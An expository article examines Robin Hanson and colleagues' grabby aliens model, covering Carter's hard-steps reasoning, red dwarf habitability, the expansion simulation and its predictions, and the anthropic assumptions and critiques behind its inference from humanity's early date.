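# Robin Hanson's grabby aliens model and its anthropic assumptions

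## Why would humans seem to have appeared early?

The grabby aliens model is a statistical model of when civilizations arise in the universe, how fast some of them spread, and how much room they leave for the rest. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed it with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they calculate that most civilizations at humanity's level should appear in the future, many of them in the very distant future, so humanity seems early. They propose that we are here now because fast-expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, and a civilization like ours can arise only before that happens.

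The universe is 13.8 billion years old. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in all, but 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest last up to about 20 trillion years, some two thousand times as long. Most of these small stars are red dwarfs, also known as M dwarfs, which make up about three-quarters of all stars. Only about 8% of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far. If planets of small stars can support life for as long as their stars shine, almost all the habitable time in the universe still lies ahead. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, puts humanity in roughly the first 0.1% of the era in which stars shine. (Humans did arrive well after the peak of star formation. "Early" here means early relative to habitable places and times.)

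Whether humanity's early date is surprising depends on what you compare it with. A selection effect is a bias that comes from how the evidence reached you; for example, nobody can observe a planet on which no observers evolved. A reference class is the set of observers or civilizations from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers in your situation. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, point out that the two assumptions often conflict, with SIA favouring a heavily populated universe and SSA counting against one.

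Hanson and colleagues call humanity early relative to all civilizations that reach our level. Appearing early is surprising only if we treat humanity as a random draw from those civilizations.

### Carter's hard steps

The ranking is based on a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Carter started from the coincidence that Earth took about 5 billion years to produce humans and the Sun lasts about 10 billion. Biology sets the first time and stellar physics the second, so there is no obvious reason for them to be within a factor of two. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes this coincidence in detail.

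If evolution typically needs far less time than the Sun provides, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically needs about 5 billion years, the coincidence is real but unexplained. Carter preferred to suppose that evolution typically needs far longer than any star like the Sun provides. In that case, a selection effect explains the coincidence, because most planets never produce observers and the few that do tend to produce them late in the time available, as Earth did.

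Carter attributed the improbability to a few hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If a step's average waiting time a is much longer than the window T in which a planet is habitable, the chance that it happens within the window is about T/a, and it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window. For n such steps, the chances multiply to give T^n divided by the product of the waiting times. The steps must happen in the right order, and only one of the n! possible orders is right, so we also divide by n!. Because the waiting times and n! are fixed, the chance of finishing n hard steps within time T grows as T^n.

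The equal spacing of the steps follows from the same picture. On a planet that succeeds, the completion times are like n points placed at random on a line of length T. These points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, each with the same average length, T/(n + 1). The final piece is the time left between the last step and the end of the window.

This spacing does not depend on how hard each step was. If one step would take 100 billion years on average and another 10,000 billion, about one in 80,000 planets habitable for 5 billion years would complete both. On those planets, the easier and harder steps each take 1.7 billion years on average, leaving 1.7 billion before the planet stops being habitable.

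Real histories will also include easy steps and fixed delays, which use up part of the window, and "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately. A try-once step lowers the odds of success without changing the exponent. Hanson and colleagues also note that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations, each unlikely in any given cell within a lifetime, yet about 40% of people develop cancer because the body has some 30 trillion cells.

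### How many steps on Earth?

The number of hard steps can be estimated from their equal spacing. Hanson and colleagues take Earth's window to be 5.4 billion years, so if e hard steps have happened here, each gap should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. They estimate e from two gaps that seem reasonably well dated.

Earth has about 1.1 billion years left before it becomes uninhabitable for complex life. Setting 5.4/(e + 1) equal to 1.1 gives e = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and setting the expression equal to 0.4 gives e = 12.5. The average of the two gaps is 0.75 billion years, which gives e = 6.2. Hanson and his coauthors use 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as their plausible range.

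This method gives only a rough estimate, because a single random gap varies by nearly as much as its own average, and estimates of the dates change. Some recent work puts the remaining life of the biosphere at 1.8 billion years, which would lower the first estimate from 3.9 to about 2.4. Hanson and his coauthors also use the value 6 inconsistently. They introduce it as the power for a large volume of space, such as a galaxy, but later use it as the power for a single planet. They say the volume power is usually larger, so a volume power of 6 would normally go with a planet power somewhat below 6, and humans would then seem somewhat less early.

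The exponent strongly affects where one should expect civilizations. With a planet power of 6, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is a million (10^6) times more likely to produce advanced life than one habitable for 5 billion, provided every step stays hard over 50 billion years. A few long-lived planets can therefore be expected to produce more civilizations than a very large number of planets like Earth.

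### The calculation

To turn this into a rank for today's date, Hanson and colleagues use their Equation 1 to calculate how much advanced life appears at each date in cosmic history. For a given date, they take the number of suitable stars born at each earlier moment and multiply it by the rate at which planets of that age complete their last hard step, which rises as age to the power n − 1. They also multiply by the share of planets still habitable at that age, then add up the results over all birth dates. Doing this for every date gives a distribution, and our percentile rank is the share of it that falls before 13.8 billion years.

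The inputs come from astronomy and some judgment. Hanson and his colleagues assume that the formation of habitable stars peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang, much later than star formation in general, because supernovae and gamma-ray bursts sterilized many early planets. They try several rates of decline after the peak. They also run a version in which small stars are much less suitable for life. In that version, a star's weight in the calculation grows with the cube of its mass, so a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass counts one-thousandth as much as the Sun. Besides n, the input with the largest effect is the maximum habitable lifetime, the longest time any planet stays suitable for advanced life.

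| Planet power n | Maximum habitable lifetime | Percentile rank of today's date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | below 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | below 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | below 8.4% (below 12.4% if small stars count for much less) |
| above 1.5 | over 1 trillion years | below 1% |

Hanson and colleagues put the result more strongly in their abstract, writing that over 99% of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and the maximum lifetime is below 50 billion years. Their own figures contradict this. With n = 6 the condition on n fails, so our rank should be under 1% even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, but they report ranks as high as about 10.6% for that case. The abstract would fit these numbers much better with "or" in place of "and".

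A one-in-ten coincidence hardly needs a theory of aliens to explain it. The puzzle becomes serious only if some planets stay habitable much longer than Earth will. But if maximum lifetimes exceed about 20 billion years and the planet power is above about 4, Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about 10% of the stars that have produced advanced life by now should be as young as the Sun. They take this as a reason to favour either a lower planet power or panspermia, in which life completed some of its steps around an older star and then travelled here.

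### Are red dwarfs habitable?

Any planet that stays habitable for hundreds of billions of years must orbit a small star, and there are many reasons to doubt that such planets suit complex life. They are more prone to tidal locking, in which one side always faces the star, and to damage from flares. They may also get too little ultraviolet light early on, go through a runaway greenhouse phase, or lose their atmospheres and plate tectonics.

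Hanson and colleagues reply that their alternative runs show the puzzle remains even if small stars are a thousand times less suitable, so a critic has to exclude them almost completely. They also reply that the listed defects matter only for life that follows a path close to Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by ocean, where most of these problems would hardly apply.

David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, raised the objection again in a video three years after the paper came out, and the astrophysicist Avi Loeb made a similar point about small stars. Hanson replied to both in a blog post, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. He grants that small stars might be unable to host life for long but calls this "far from obvious", again because of ocean worlds. He also agrees that it is modestly surprising to find ourselves at a star as large as the Sun.

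In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping analyzes the two oddities together, using today's date and the Sun's mass as his data. He simulates a million stars, each with a birth date and a mass, and counts how many could host observers at each moment. The hypothesis that every star can host observers and we were just lucky does about 1,600 times worse than a model in which stars below some critical mass host none. A model that limits how long planets stay suitable, but doesn't exclude small stars, does 33 times worse than the critical-mass model because it helps explain our date but not our star's mass. The most cautious version of the analysis rules out, with 95% confidence, observers at stars below 0.34 solar masses, which make up about two-thirds of all stars.

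Kipping also tests a universal cut-off date of the kind that grabby aliens would impose. It fits about half as well as the limit on planet lifetimes, and by his published figures it trails the model with no observers at small stars by about 70 to 1. Again, the problem is that it doesn't explain why we orbit a yellow star rather than a small one. *Solar Hegemony* leaves out hard steps, but adding them would not help a cut-off explain this. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, notes that hard steps greatly reduce our chances of orbiting a yellow star unless tidally locked planets are uninhabitable. A cut-off cancels the advantage that small stars get from living longer, but they would still be far more numerous.

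There is reason to read less into the 1,600 to 1 figure, which measures how badly one hypothesis does, that all stars are equally hospitable throughout their lives. Brewer and colleagues treat the number of observers at each type of star as unknown, so a single observation shifts beliefs only to a limited extent. They compare it to learning about the populations of Wales and the United States from having been born in Wales. Someone who began with no idea of the proportions should raise their probability that Wales is larger from 1/2 to 3/4. Similarly, our position near a Sun-like star is evidence against red dwarfs hosting a large majority of all life. It is compatible with their hosting about as much as Sun-like stars do, and possibly with most of that life lying in the future.

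Telescope observations may do more than statistics to settle whether red dwarf planets can support life. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope are consistent with two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 having no atmosphere, and the data on a third, further out, remain inconclusive. If Kipping is right about red dwarfs, the earliness puzzle becomes much smaller. His preferred version also caps a planet's suitable life at 10 billion years, on geological grounds, which corresponds to the top row of the table. We would then be only somewhat early, at odds of around one in ten, and there would be little left for a deadline to explain.

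### Were there any hard steps?

Criticisms of Carter's reasoning go back to the 1980s, although Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills and colleagues built these criticisms into a full alternative in a 2025 reassessment in *Science Advances*.

Mills and colleagues consider five candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the complex cells of plants and animals, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The steps are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and they accept that this rough regularity makes the hard-steps model more plausible. The main evidence that the steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. Earlier instances may have died out and left no trace. For example,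 an amoeba of the genus *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we wouldn't know about them. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have filled the niche and kept others from evolving the same trait.

Carter dismissed the idea that evolution was quick and easy because he could think of no reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues propose that the reason was a lack of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the past 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. Conditions were also unsuitable for complex cells and animals, probably until about 2.2 billion years ago. On this view, we appeared late because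 Earth became habitable for us late. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they concede that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, it would be a hard step too, but a geological one. They suggest looking at other planets, because if no step is hard, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

A delay such as the wait for oxygen adds nothing to the exponent. If every planet needed about as long as Earth did, civilizations would appear a fixed time after their stars formed, and long-lived stars would have no advantage. On Hanson and colleagues' standard curve for habitable stars, about a fifth form before the Sun did, so our rank would be around 20%. But a single hard step brings the puzzle back if planets of small stars stay habitable for over a trillion years and count equally. Our rank is then below 1% at every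 exponent Hanson and colleagues consider.

The origin of life is an obvious candidate for that one step. Life began early on Earth, but that may be a selection effect. If evolution needs about 4 billion years to produce intelligent observers, we would not be here if life had started late. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, corrects for this. Fossils 3.7 billion years old gave odds of only about 3 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed, which raises the odds to 13 to 1. Kipping warns that this date may be wrong and that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

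Those odds also depend on treating everything between the first life and humans as a single step. Kipping's formula is the length of the window divided by twice the time life took to appear, or 5.3/(2 × 0.2). With five hard steps after the origin of life instead of one, the same reasoning replaces the 2 with a 6, and the odds drop to about 4 to 1. Brewer and colleagues likewise conclude that life's early start does not rule out a universe in which life is very rare. A quick origin of life would also eliminate only one of the candidate hard steps.

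Hanson answers the claim that there were no hard steps by pointing to the absence of visible alien civilizations. The observable universe has about 10^24 stars. Unless planets like ours are extremely rare, easy evolution would fill it with civilizations at our level, and since we see no sign of any that expanded, the chance that one like ours ever does so would have to be tiny. Hanson finds that hard to believe. He could more easily accept that Earth is a very rare kind of place or that life faced enormous try-once steps early on, but neither would contribute to the exponent n. The lack of visible civilizations can therefore be evidence that civilizations like ours are rare without being evidence for a high n, and n, together with the lifetimes of planets, is what makes us look early.

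## How does the grabby aliens model work, and what does it predict?

Hanson and colleagues derive the deadline for civilizations like ours from a few rules. Once a grabby civilization appears, it spreads in every direction at a steady speed that is the same for all grabby civilizations. It visibly changes the space it takes, and no civilization like ours can arise there afterwards. It never dies out, although another grabby civilization may displace it.

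Every grabby civilization grows out of a quiet one, within about ten million years of the quiet one's appearance. Only one in every R quiet civilizations becomes grabby, and the rest have no effect on the model. The chance that a grabby civilization has appeared in a given galaxy-sized region by time t grows as (t/k)^n, where k is a constant that sets the timescale and n is the volume power, which extends the hard-steps rule from planets to large volumes. Once another grabby civilization's frontier reaches the region, the region can no longer produce a grabby civilization of its own.

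Much of this comes from S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treated expanding civilizations like bubbles in a boiling liquid, which start at random places and grow until they fill the space. If X is the average number of civilizations whose frontiers would have reached a random point by now, the chance that none has reached it is e^(−X), which is also the share of the universe still empty. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, then used the time when humanity appeared to estimate how often such civilizations appear.

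Hanson and colleagues kept this approach but used the hard-steps power law instead of Olson's standard rule, under which civilizations appear 4.5 to 6 billion years after their planets form.

### Three parameters and three facts

The model has three unknowns: the volume power n, the timescale k and the expansion speed s. We can estimate n (about 6) from Earth's history, k from the date humanity appeared, and s from the absence of visible aliens.

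To estimate k, Hanson and colleagues treat today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations appear. They calculate that even this single draw determines the birth rate to within about a factor of two when n is at least 3.

Our date can be used this way even though humanity isn't grabby and may never be. If our descendants did expand, they would start within about ten million years, so the start date would still be about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump 1.3 meters instead of the 0.5 meters you manage on Earth. You would then know that the planet's gravity is about as strong as that of Mars, whether or not you jump. The model assumes, as this argument requires, that humanity has some chance of expanding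 and that early and late civilizations are equally likely to become grabby.

### The simulation

Hanson and colleagues can run every simulation at speed 1. Halving the speed only halves the distances between civilizations, and changing k only stretches the timescale. They scatter 100 million candidate origins at random positions in a cube, with times between 0 and 1 drawn from the power law. They then go through the candidates from earliest to latest and delete each one that an earlier survivor would already have reached. At speed 1, a survivor has reached a later origin if the distance between the two origins is smaller than the time between them.

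In a simplified example on a line instead of a cube, one civilization starts at position 0 at time 0.5. By time 0.8 it has spread 0.3 in each direction, so the simulation deletes a candidate at position 0.2 and time 0.8. A candidate at position 0.4 and time 0.7 survives, because the first civilization has spread only 0.2 by then. The two civilizations' frontiers meet at position 0.3 at time 0.8.

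These deletions make our date typical. The power law alone would put most civilizations far in the future, but by then there is no empty space for them to start in. The late survivors start in the gaps between earlier civilizations and end up smaller.

Hanson and colleagues convert the simulated times to years by choosing a rank for humanity among the survivors, say the 30th percentile, and setting the time at that rank equal to 13.8 billion years. They repeat this for every rank and give all ranks equal weight, which is the uniform-rank assumption.

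The model uses coordinates that stretch with the expanding universe and assumes that distances grow as time to the power 2/3. A volume power n of 6 in ordinary time then becomes 18 in the simulation. An expansion power of 0.9 fits the universe's actual growth better and would in effect make n about three times larger, but Hanson and his coauthors chose 2/3 because it gives less extreme results.

### Why the sky would look empty

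Hanson and colleagues argue that a selection effect, separate from the deadline, explains why we see no grabby civilizations even if they already hold much of the universe. If aliens expand almost as fast as light, those near enough to see would usually have arrived already, and we would not be here to look.

The two survivors on the line show how expansion speed affects whether a new civilization can see an older one. If civilizations expand at a third of the speed of light, light from the first origin reaches position 0.4 at time 0.63. The second civilization starts there at time 0.7, so it can see the first from the beginning. If they expand at three-quarters of the speed of light, the light doesn't arrive until time 0.8, so the second civilization can't see the first when it starts. The first civilization's frontier would arrive at time 0.9 if nothing stopped it.

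In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the time between seeing aliens and meeting them as a tiny window for detection. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at three-quarters of the speed of light becomes visible about 330 million years before it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, it becomes visible only 10 million years before.

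Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, derives the chance of seeing anyone. Every civilization we could see must have started in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to reach us. Those that would have arrived by now started in a narrower cone inside it. If v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the narrower cone has v³ times the volume, and we know it contains no origins because we are here. The average number of visible civilizations is therefore X(1/v³ − 1). If h is the share of the universe already held, e^(−X) equals 1 − h, and the chance of seeing at least one civilization is

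1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

If grabby aliens hold 40% of the universe, this chance is 97% at half the speed of light, 50% at three-quarters and 17% at nine-tenths. Hanson and colleagues similarly find from their simulations that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our empty sky very badly, and they conclude that grabby aliens expand at more than half the speed of light. But they can't also count the empty sky as a successful prediction, because they used it to estimate the speed.

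### What the model predicts

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, if civilizations stop expanding where they meet and keep what they have. If our descendants expand, they should meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With a higher volume power, civilizations originate closer together in time, so each gets fewer galaxies and meets its neighbors sooner.

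They give detailed numbers for two scenarios. The ranges below run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the angles are correct only if the published values are in radians.

| | Half the speed of light, volume power 6 | Three-quarters the speed of light, volume power 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin date, after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time from origin until meeting aliens | 0.49 to 2.23 billion years | 0.19 to 0.88 billion years |
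| Time from origin until seeing aliens | 0 | 0 to 0.43 billion years |
| Width of the largest alien volume in the sky | 8° to 52° | 0° to 18° |
| Share of the universe still empty | 32 to 83% | 29 to 81% |

The first scenario fits our situation poorly. At least three-quarters of its civilizations can see aliens when they start, often as regions that look many times wider than the Moon. We would also still be fairly early, with more than three-quarters of origins coming after today, because Hanson and colleagues match simulated times to our date using only civilizations with empty skies, which tend to be early. In the second scenario, our date falls just inside the middle half of origins, and at least a quarter of civilizations start with an empty sky.

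The uniform-rank assumption affects some of these results more than others. Hanson and colleagues say it affects the origin dates in years, the waiting times until civilizations see or meet each other, and the relation between a civilization's date and its size. The number of galaxies per civilization should be included too, because they use our date to convert simulated volumes into galaxies. What a civilization sees in its sky when it starts depends only on the expansion speed and the volume power. The share of the universe held at each rank doesn't depend on the assumption either, but the "40 to 50% now" figure does, because it requires assuming which rank is ours.

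Another reason for caution about the longer waits and larger territories is that they come mostly from cases in which humanity is among the first grabby origins. In those cases, most other civilizations appear after the peak in habitable star formation, where a simple power law is a worse approximation. Hanson and colleagues say these parts of their results are less trustworthy.

### Quiet civilizations and the search for them

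The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, mostly looks for civilizations in our own galaxy. The model has no estimate of how many quiet civilizations exist, but it links their number to the transition chance, 1/R. For a volume power of 6 and expansion near the speed of light, Hanson and colleagues calculate how large R must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilization:

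| Where the quiet civilization is | R needed to expect one |
|---|---|
| Active somewhere on our past light cone | over 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time so far | over 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | over 10 million |

The middle figure comes from a rough calculation. Hanson and colleagues count even small star clusters as galaxies, so the Milky Way counts as about a thousand average ones. A grabby civilization that ends up with 10 million galaxies therefore holds the equivalent of 10,000 Milky Ways. For each of those to have had one quiet civilization, there must be about 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one.

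The figures for active civilizations are based on an assumed lifetime of a million years. If civilizations last only a tenth as long, R must be ten times larger. Slower expansion reduces the requirements. At half the speed of light, they fall by a factor of four for active civilizations and eight for civilizations that existed at any time.

This puts optimism about SETI in conflict with optimism about humanity's future. In a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors, the median answer for humanity was an R of about 2.5. With an R that low, the galaxy would almost certainly have had no other civilizations. If SETI has a good chance of finding an active civilization nearby, civilizations like ours almost never expand, perhaps because they die out or run into permanent limits.

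Kipping and Loeb took the figure of 10,000 to mean that humanity has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby. The project's website, Grabby Aliens, invites this reading by giving the figure and saying that our own chance is the inverse of the ratio. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that the paper doesn't estimate R. If our galaxy has had no other civilizations, he says, then 10,000 is an upper bound on R, and our chances could be much better than 1 in 10,000. That bound is loose. Even if the expected number of other civilizations in our galaxy were one, there would be a 37% chance of none, and SETI has examined too few stars to show that the galaxy has had none.

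### Would anyone expand, and how fast?

Hanson and colleagues use selection to argue that some civilizations would expand. In Earth's history, species and cultures that could spread into new territory usually did, and selection favored the behavior that helped them spread. Even if most civilizations stayed home, the few that expanded would take nearly all the space. Olson adds that expansion could require as little as a single probe that copies itself. All the precedents come from one planet, though, and none involves crossing between galaxies.

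Kipping proposed instead that the chance of a civilization like ours becoming grabby is "just incredibly small". In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), he later calculated how rare expansion would have to be. He dropped the model's hard steps, which he considers a weak point, and assumed that expansions start at a constant rate per galaxy, beginning 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of the speed of light, expansions from one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

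These results make Kipping's earlier proposal harder to accept. If a typical galaxy had produced even a thousand civilizations like ours, the universe would be more than half full unless fewer than one in a billion of them had launched an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light. Kipping calls this required rarity a fine-tuning problem. In his model, expanding civilizations can fill the universe without any hard steps. He doesn't extend the model into the far future, so it doesn't address why we appeared so early.

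Loeb objects that travel near the speed of light would take an unrealistic amount of energy and shielding. Hanson answers that these aliens would be millions to billions of years more advanced than us, and that humans already have promising designs for reaching 15% of the speed of light. He adds that he inferred the high speed from data rather than assuming it. But the inference only works if such speeds are possible. If nothing could expand faster than 15% of the speed of light, Olson's formula gives an even chance of an empty sky only when aliens hold about 0.2% of the universe. Our date would then come long before most origins, and humanity would look early again. So if Loeb is right, Hanson has to give up either the model's explanation of our date or its assumption that aliens are visible.

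Kipping's other complaint is that no experiment could falsify the claim that aliens expand at nearly the speed of light. Hanson doesn't see the problem, because once we saw the aliens we could confirm a fast speed as easily as a slow one, and we will learn much sooner how fast we can travel ourselves. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), Kipping and Geraint Lewis had also written that searches of other galaxies could "in principle" verify the idea.

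Such searches may find nothing even if the model is right. A search of about 100,000 nearby galaxies for waste heat from large-scale technology had found none by 2015. Olson calculated that the nearest visible civilization is at least 250 million light-years away in nearly all his scenarios. If civilizations expand at 90% of the speed of light, he found, we should expect to see fewer than one at any distance. For now, we will probably learn more from studying the model's inputs, such as whether red dwarf planets are habitable, than from looking for the aliens.

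### Expansion that is hard to see

The speed estimate also assumes that grabby civilizations look different from a distance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) disputes that assumption. Ivliev expects advanced civilizations to send out small AI-run robotic probes as backups of their knowledge and biology. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev argues that such a program would require so few resources that some civilizations would choose it even if the risk of disaster at home were small. The probes would use little power, stay dormant for long periods and limit their own copying, so an empty sky would be only weak evidence that nobody is expanding.

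Replying to a similar objection in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hanson said that much of the paper deals with quiet aliens and allows them to vastly outnumber loud ones. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the quiet civilizations counted in R take no territory. He also replied, more relevantly, that he and his coauthors did consider the possibility that alien territory looks only slightly different and that astronomers haven't noticed it yet. In that case, we couldn't infer anything about expansion speed from the empty sky, and if expansion is slow enough, there could be many long circular borders in the sky for astronomers to find.

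The deadline requires only that aliens stop new civilizations from arising, whether or not the aliens are visible. Kipping's 2026 model, for example, makes no assumption about what occupied regions look like. Ivliev's probes would probably not create a deadline, because he expects them to avoid interfering with living worlds. New civilizations could keep appearing among them for trillions of years, and our early appearance would still need an explanation. Ivliev also thinks the simplest reading of the evidence is that no old civilization capable of this kind of expansion arose close enough to reach us.

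## Which anthropic assumption does the argument use, and does it support the conclusion?

The model describes what grabby aliens would do if they exist. The case for thinking that they do exist is an inference from our date, and it has five premises:

1. If nothing cut the process short, most civilizations at our level would appear long after today.
2. We should reason as if humanity were a random draw from all the civilizations that ever reach our level.
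3. Our date would therefore be surprising in a universe without a deadline.
4. Grabby civilizations would impose a deadline that makes our date ordinary.
5. No other explanation of our date is as good and as plausible to begin with.

Astronomy and biology bear on whether most civilizations would appear later, and the simulations show how a deadline would work, but no observation could show that humanity is a random draw. Hanson and colleagues introduce this premise in one sentence, saying that they have no good reason to expect our place and time to be unusual among the origins of grabby civilizations. They use it in two ways. If grabby aliens exist, the premise allows them to set the model's timescale from our date. They also rely on it to treat our date as evidence that grabby aliens exist, which is more controversial.

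Tristan Cook, who rebuilt the model in 2022 to test it under several anthropic assumptions, thinks the paper implicitly uses SSA with a reference class of observers in civilizations that are not yet grabby, whether or not they become grabby later. He compares the reasoning to the doomsday argument, according to which our early place among all humans suggests that humanity will probably end soon. In both cases, a hypothesis gains support because it rules out later observers who would have made us unusual.

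### A toy comparison

An invented example shows how much the reference class matters. In World A, one civilization appears at our date and 99 appear later, and none ever expands. In World B, one appears at our date and one appears later, and then grabby civilizations fill the universe with a million times as many observers as a civilization like ours has. All non-grabby civilizations have equal populations, and the two worlds start out equally probable.

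| Rule | World A | World B | Which world it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, observers in civilizations not yet grabby | 1 in 100 are at our date | 1 in 2 are at our date | B, by 50 to 1 |
| SSA, all observers | 1 in 100 | about 1 in a million | A, by about 10,000 to 1 |
| SSA, only observers with exactly our evidence | all | all | neither |
| SIA | one civilization in our position | one civilization in our position | neither |

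Only the reference class that Cook attributes to the paper favours the world with grabby aliens. Cook himself finds that class an odd choice. He thinks it would be more natural to include everyone, or else only the observers whose experiences are identical to yours. (SIA is indifferent here because both worlds have the same number of civilizations at our date. In fuller models that number varies, and SIA does take sides.)

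The 50 to 1 ratio in favour of World B measures only the strength of the evidence. If World B had started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, this evidence would raise it to about 5%.

### Why count civilizations and not people?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the paper weights every civilization equally, regardless of population, which no standard anthropic principle does. Under SSA, a civilization with ten times as many people should count ten times as much. Cook agreed with him on this.

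Equal weighting has a precedent. Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, discusses the physicist Alexander Vilenkin's "principle of mediocrity", under which we should expect to be a typical civilization rather than typical individuals. Olum doubts that it is right. If you are invited to an experiment with equal numbers of 10-person and 1,000-person groups, you should be about 99% sure that you will be in one of the large groups, and discussing the question with your group doesn't change that.

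Population matters less to the argument than this dispute suggests, though. If every later civilization in the toy worlds had ten times our population, SSA over civilizations not yet grabby would favour World B by 90 to 1 instead of 50 to 1. If they had a tenth of our population, it would still favour World B by about 10 to 1, whereas counting the grabby observers reverses the result.

One of Hanson's coauthors defends the paper's method with an argument about bets. Each civilization could record a prediction of the distance to its nearest grabby neighbour, and an intergalactic council could compare the predictions later. Each civilization makes one prediction, so the method that gives the best predictions overall will weight civilizations equally. This is a reasonable way to estimate distances if the model is right, but it can't show that the model is right, because a universe without grabby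 aliens would never have a council. If civilizations at our date bet on whether they are in World A or World B, the fair odds are even, because each world has one such civilization.

Byrnes also asks why we should update on our civilization being early but not on ourselves being early among humans. If our descendants fill thousands of galaxies, almost all humans will live after us, so the same reasoning would count against that future. This is the doomsday argument, which Hanson rejects, even though someone who accepts one argument seems committed to the other.

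His reasons make the problem worse. In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998), Hanson objects that the argument has us start from a kind of amnesia, in which we know that we exist somewhere in human history but not where. He also finds no satisfactory principle for choosing the reference class. In his example with four possible universes, one of which never contains humans, someone who finds she is an early human should put the probability of early doom at 60% if the class is humans, 68% if it also includes their posthuman successors, and 32% if it includes monkeys as well. (Hanson gives 72% for the second figure, but his formula yields 68%.) He adds that the reasoning is hard to justify "outside a religious image where souls wait for God to choose their bodies". Byrnes makes much the same complaint about grabby aliens, saying that no process ever assigned him to a civilization.

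In 1998, Hanson suggested replacing the doomsday reasoning with a method that treats you as equally likely to be at any point in space and time, even one occupied by a rock, and then updates on what you observe. If that didn't work, he preferred to return to ordinary priors over universes and exclude those that conflict with the evidence. If the two toy worlds are the same size, neither method favours one over the other, so neither would make our date evidence for grabby aliens in this example.

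### Why are we not grabby ourselves?

In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) applies Hanson and colleagues' reasoning to the grabby aliens themselves. Hanson and colleagues argue that if civilizations kept appearing around red dwarfs for trillions of years, we would probably be in one of those. They take the fact that we aren't as a reason to believe in a deadline. But if grabby civilizations fill the universe with observers, the same reasoning implies that we would probably be in a grabby civilization, so we are early with or without a deadline.

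A natural reply is to exclude grabby observers from the class because we know we aren't grabby, but Barta answers that we know just as well that we don't orbit a red dwarf. A class limited to observers who originate around yellow stars would exclude both groups and make us trivially typical, while a class of everyone who lives on a planet would include both, and we would still be early. The paper's argument requires a class that includes the red dwarf civilizations but excludes the grabby ones. The best case for such a class is probably that the model is about when civilizations arise independently, which colonies don't. That makes the class convenient for the calculation but doesn't explain why we should think of ourselves as drawn from it.

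Ken Olum, a physicist at Tufts University, raised the underlying problem in 2004. He imagined a civilization that fills its galaxy, with ten billion people on each of a billion planets. If only 10% of existing civilizations are like this, only about one person in 100 million lives outside them. Counting future people, or civilizations that spread to other galaxies, makes our position in a small civilization even stranger. Olum concluded that either almost no civilizations grow large, for reasons we don't know, or something is wrong with our anthropic reasoning or our picture of the universe.

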